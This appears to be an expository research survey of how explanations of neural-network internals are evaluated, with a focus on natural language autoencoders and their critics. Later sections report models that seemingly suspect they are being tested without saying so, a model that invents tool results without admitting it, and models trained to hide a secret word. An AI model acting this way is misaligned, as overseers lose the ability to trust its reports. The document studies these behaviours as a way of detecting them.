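*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) compared human and GPT-4 explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Paid contractors wrote and evaluated explanations, and GPT-4 explained all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons.

The researchers scored each explanation by forward simulation on a single neuron. A language model read the explanation and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word or word fragment in a text (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and OpenAI reports that the vast majority of GPT-4's scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

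An explanation may score low through no fault of its writer, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts may have no accurate short description. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron's response. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also tested GPT-4's explanations with interventions, and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

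#### Choosing between two pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood units in nine vision models without asking them to describe the units. More than 1,900 online workers saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new pictures activated it more.

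When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 60 percent of them. They did worse when the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, although researchers often use such images to explain units.

Larger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to interpret. None of the networks was easier than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Networks that made more human-like decisions were not easier to interpret either, so human-like behavior is a poor reason to expect people to understand a network's parts.

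The 80 percent figure also overstates people's understanding. The two photographs were those that activated the unit most and least, which made the choice as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply.

#### What has changed since

Later work has addressed this reliance on extreme examples. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 1,000 pictures, all of them poodles, and the collection contains 100 dogs. The explanation "dogs" fits the ten strongest activations but wrongly predicts a response to 90 other pictures, so the correlation between "contains a dog" and the neuron's response is only 0.30. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore had online workers label pictures from the whole range of activations and used this correlation as the score. The design described in its 2026 supplement uses three workers per picture and 180 pictures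 per neuron, and the expected error in the correlation is still around 20 to 25 percent.

Researchers have also largely moved from neurons to features. A model can have millions of features, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out, so people cannot label them all by hand. Language models now do most of the labelling and have become better at it. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that runs its own experiments on units in image networks. On artificial units with known behaviour, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of people with the same tools.

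### Choosing the participants

Online workers are a reasonable choice when a task requires only ordinary perception, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, and when researchers need many people. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed 50 people per group to reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points. Because online workers may not pay attention, Zimmermann and colleagues included practice questions and questions with obvious answers, and excluded people who failed them.

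Many explanations make sense only to experts. A feature for preeclampsia means little to someone who has never heard of the disorder, and only a strong player can judge whether AlphaZero's moves share an unfamiliar idea. But experts can also predict a model's behavior from what they know about the subject. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Morrison and colleagues in which wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts, presumably because experts could rely on their own knowledge. A study with experts therefore needs a control group of equally knowledgeable people who receive no explanation.

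Interpretability researchers are the obvious participants if the explanation is about activations and is meant for other researchers, but they can also see patterns that aren't there. When Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of random sentences themselves, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not in 38 percent of the sets. Levy and colleagues found no benefit from familiarity with reasoning texts, but reading such texts is different from studying how models produce them. Their test is public, so it would be easy to check whether interpretability researchers score above 29 percent.

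### Language models as participants

Forward simulation with people is slow and expensive, so Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the participant and ran 24,560 versions of their experiment for about $7. This lets researchers compare many methods before choosing which to test on people, though Poché and colleagues do not consider it a replacement for human studies.

Mills and colleagues tested whether four kinds of explanation helped GPT-4 predict the answers of two small language models. GPT-4 estimated how likely a model was to answer "yes" to questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. For each new question, the researchers gave it the ten most similar earlier questions with the model's answers and, except in the control condition, explanations. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation improved its predictions.

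This could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 could not use them. Mills and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. Its results broadly agreed with human participants' results, with some exceptions.

A language model can also be worse than people at using an explanation, so testing with one can underestimate how much the explanation would help people. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the models that predicted neurons' activations in Bills and colleagues' experiments did not reach human performance. Testing with a language model can also overestimate an explanation's usefulness to people, because the model can use a long, tedious explanation that most people would give up on. Its success shows that the explanation contains useful information, which may be all that an automated system needs, but finding out whether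 a doctor could use the explanation during an appointment requires testing it with doctors.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulated participants without human ones only for exploration, such as finding flaws in an experiment or choosing between designs. This caution seems justified here because language models often produce false positives, which could make a useless explanation look helpful. To draw firm conclusions about people, researchers can combine a small human sample with a larger simulated one and correct for the difference between them.

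Suppose GPT-4, simulating human participants, correctly predicts a model's answers to 70 percent of 5,000 questions. On a random 200 of these, GPT-4 gets 72 percent right and people get 61 percent. Subtracting this 11-point difference from 70 percent gives an estimate of 59 percent for people on all 5,000 questions. This correction needs new human data for each type of explanation, because GPT-4 may overestimate how much people learn from a long text but not from a heatmap.

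## Descriptions of activations in plain English

Bills and colleagues scored a written explanation of a neuron by how well a language model could predict the neuron's activity from it. A natural language autoencoder extends this idea to a whole activation by training one model to describe the activation so that another can rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Its descriptions are a few lines of ordinary English, which is how people usually explain themselves.

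### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation, and the code is a text of fewer than 500 words and word fragments. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe the activation, which is inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description, without access to the text that the original model was processing.

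Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor closely reproduce the activations, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. This method doesn't need correct descriptions to train on, whereas Plunkett and colleagues needed the right answers to train models to report their own weights.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which applies the r² that McGrath and colleagues used for their chess probes to whole activations:

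FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. The double bars with the 2 stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.15 from their reconstructions and 0.5 from the average activation, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

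The method first scales every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. A squared distance of 0.15 then corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees between the activation and its reconstruction.

### Why the text stays readable

Good reconstruction doesn't require readable text. The two models could develop a private code of nonsense words, each standing for some direction in the activations. In some early runs that started from unmodified copies of the model, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

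Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations at the end of each piece, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

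During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability p that the verbalizer now gives each possible next word with the probability q it gave that word after the warm start:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Suppose there are only two possible words, and the verbalizer gave each a probability of 0.5 after the warm start. If it now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If the word now at 0.9 were a nonsense word that started at 0.01, the divergence would be 3.8, about ten times as much. The verbalizer can still change its wording, but a private code would have to improve the reconstructions enough to outweigh the penalty.

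The two models do not seem to have developed such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

The warm start and the penalty explain why the descriptions read well, so their fluency is not evidence that they are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible claims. After the main training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70). A language model judged 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal autoencoder. The normal one had started at 21 percent, so its descriptions became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. Nobody checked how reliable the judge was, but the similar variance scores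 suggest that training for reconstruction does little to remove implausible claims.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test whether the descriptions are connected to what a model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

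The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

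The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may have made the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

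The edit changed neither "even" nor "odd", so it probably affected the answer through something the model represented about the reward. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment does not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. For example, a description might claim that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If mentioning those words is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, deleting the claim about softening bad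 news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction away from the activation.

Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but may know nothing about what he did.

Other experiments confirm that the descriptions are good at identifying what an activation contains. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations from word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they would add the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtract the one for "man". Across four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions of the combinations contained the fourth word of the analogy ("queen"), and almost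 none contained the subtracted word. Even in analogies where the activation for the third word ("woman") never led to the fourth word on its own, the combination did so 77 to 82 percent of the time.

Identifying what an activation represents can be useful even if nobody knows what role it plays. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a mistake in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

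The descriptions also contain many invented details. For example, a description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The researchers deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, so reconstruction favours true claims to some extent. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. A false claim about the right subject can therefore help the reconstructor, which may be one reason the share of false claims hardly changed during training. These trends were noisy, and the experiment covered only claims about the text, not claims that explain what the model is doing.

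#### The comparison with human self-report

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in people, who can accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about why they decided as they did, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. In the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers could recognise false explanations only because they had recorded the original choices separately. The wording of the explanations would have helped little, since Johansson and colleagues analysed them in 2006 and found few systematic differences between those for real choices and those for switched ones.

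Šekrst and Geld also discuss a patient who had surgery to separate his brain hemispheres. The hemisphere that controls speech saw a picture of a chicken claw, and the other saw a snow scene. When he had to choose matching pictures, his left hand pointed to a shovel. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it made up a reason based on the chicken claw.

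The verbalizer also has limited information because it receives only one activation, not the rest of the process. It describes the activation after the model has computed it, so it is unlike a person thinking aloud.

#### Does the model believe it is being tested?

The distinction between identifying and explaining matters most when a description seems to reveal something the model has not written. In safety tests, some descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 activations per transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description indicated such a suspicion. They counted 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate tended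 to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the suspicion and fell when they steered it away.

These results are good evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only artificial wording or benchmark format would respond the same way. The evidence therefore does not establish that the state is a belief about being tested. They also criticise how Anthropic presented the method to the public. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts", which may encourage readers to treat a description as the model's testimony about itself.

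### Comparing descriptions with false rivals

If reconstruction mainly rewards identification, the reconstructor should be good at distinguishing descriptions of different activations but poor at distinguishing a true description of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï tested this on a public autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using one activation from each of 40 chatbot conversations.

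The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the description whose reconstruction was closer in direction to the real activation won. The verbalizer's own description counted as the true one. It was first compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations and won all 320 comparisons.

Denamganaï then tested the true description against copies into which another language model had introduced false claims. One copy, for example, changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The test included only copies whose change in meaning a language model had confirmed. The true description won 60 percent of the comparisons with copies that contained one false claim (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 73 percent), when guessing would give 50 percent. Across copies with one, two or four false claims, the figures ranged from 56 to 64 percent.

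The angles between the reconstructions and the real activations help explain this result. The reconstruction from the true description was about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough for such a small change, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. This matches the increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised rewording a true description much more than making one of its claims false.

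The reconstructor took the place of a human reader in this experiment. It had the advantages of training together with the verbalizer and having its output compared with the real activation, which a human reader would not have. The poor result is therefore a bad sign for human readers, although a person might notice a contradiction that the reconstructor misses.

Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbalizer's description was true. Since such descriptions often contain invented details, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50 percent. The experiment covers one autoencoder for a fairly small model, and it tested only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation, such as whether a user asked about trademarks. It did not test claims about what the model plans or intends, which are the ones researchers most want to check.

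### Better autoencoders and harder tests

These results do not show that the method cannot improve. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a partial reply to the criticism by changing how autoencoders work and testing them on audit tasks with known answers. They used Qwen3-8B and combined three changes:

- The verbalizer sees activations from 28 layers at the chosen position instead of from one.
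- It also receives a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions in the text.
- During a short final phase of training, a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones.

The improved autoencoder did better than the original on most tests, and its claims about the text were more accurate. The timing of the reward for true claims mattered because the descriptions became vague when the researchers applied it throughout training. This reduced the number of false claims but did not make the descriptions more informative.

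Bazzani and Mossing also trained a separate version that can describe an average of up to 256 positions at once. This would reduce the compute needed to examine long transcripts, but it works better for some kinds of information than others. In models trained to conceal a secret word, traces of the word were strongest at the start of the answer, so averaging over more positions diluted them.

#### The audit tests

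One group of tests measured whether descriptions reveal information that Qwen3-8B has trouble reporting. The model judged the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions can therefore reveal useful information, although, as with information found by a probe, the model may not use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains.

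A second test checked whether the descriptions indicated that Qwen3-8B had made up a result. The model had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it reliably invented the result without admitting it. Descriptions of transcripts without fabrication wrongly indicated fabrication only about 1 percent of the time. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

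Their test of hints comes closest to asking for an explanation. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they repeated that question without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake, as in the tests with planted hints. Another language model then read a description of the activation at the last mark and estimated the probability that the mark had influenced the answer. A description that only identified the activation as belonging to a marked option would not help, because the mark was there whether or not it had caused the mistake.

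Neither the changes to the autoencoder nor training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps improved the results of this test. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in which case no description of it could do much better. Bazzani and Mossing mention a study by Karvonen and colleagues that also suggests this. In it, several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

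Their results also support part of Šekrst and Geld's objection. Every test score improved early in training, but some later fell while the reconstructions kept improving. This happened to the scores for the historical period of books and for the methods the model might have used to solve maths problems. So even within a single training run, a better reconstruction score does not always mean more useful descriptions.

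The reward for true claims does not solve this problem either, because it does not cover claims about the model's inner state. The language model that judges the descriptions can check "the user asks about trademarks" against the text, but it has nothing against which to check "the model wants to hide its mistake". Fewer errors about the text could even make such untested claims look more trustworthy.

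### Checking a single claim

Šekrst and Geld propose a check based on the steering method from the rhyme experiment. Suppose a description includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. A researcher replaces only this claim with "the model is deciding to state the bad news bluntly" and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score provides no support for the claim. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the reply becomes blunter.

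The check needs a control for wording. Changing one word moves the reconstruction very little, and the steering formula scales this small difference to a length the researcher chooses. Much of the difference may come from the wording rather than the meaning. The researcher should therefore also reword the claim without changing its meaning and steer with the resulting difference at the same strength. If this also makes the reply blunter, the first result is not evidence for the claim.

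Even a successful check may fit several explanations. Šekrst and Geld note that the steering in the experiment with even numbers may have changed a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or only a tendency towards certain outputs. To separate some of these, the researcher could keep the same steering in place and ask the model whether the formula rewards even numbers. The model should be more likely to answer "no" if the steering changed what it represents about the reward, but not if the steering only made it tend to write odd numbers.

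A failed check does not refute the claim either, because the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the "mouse" description, Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.
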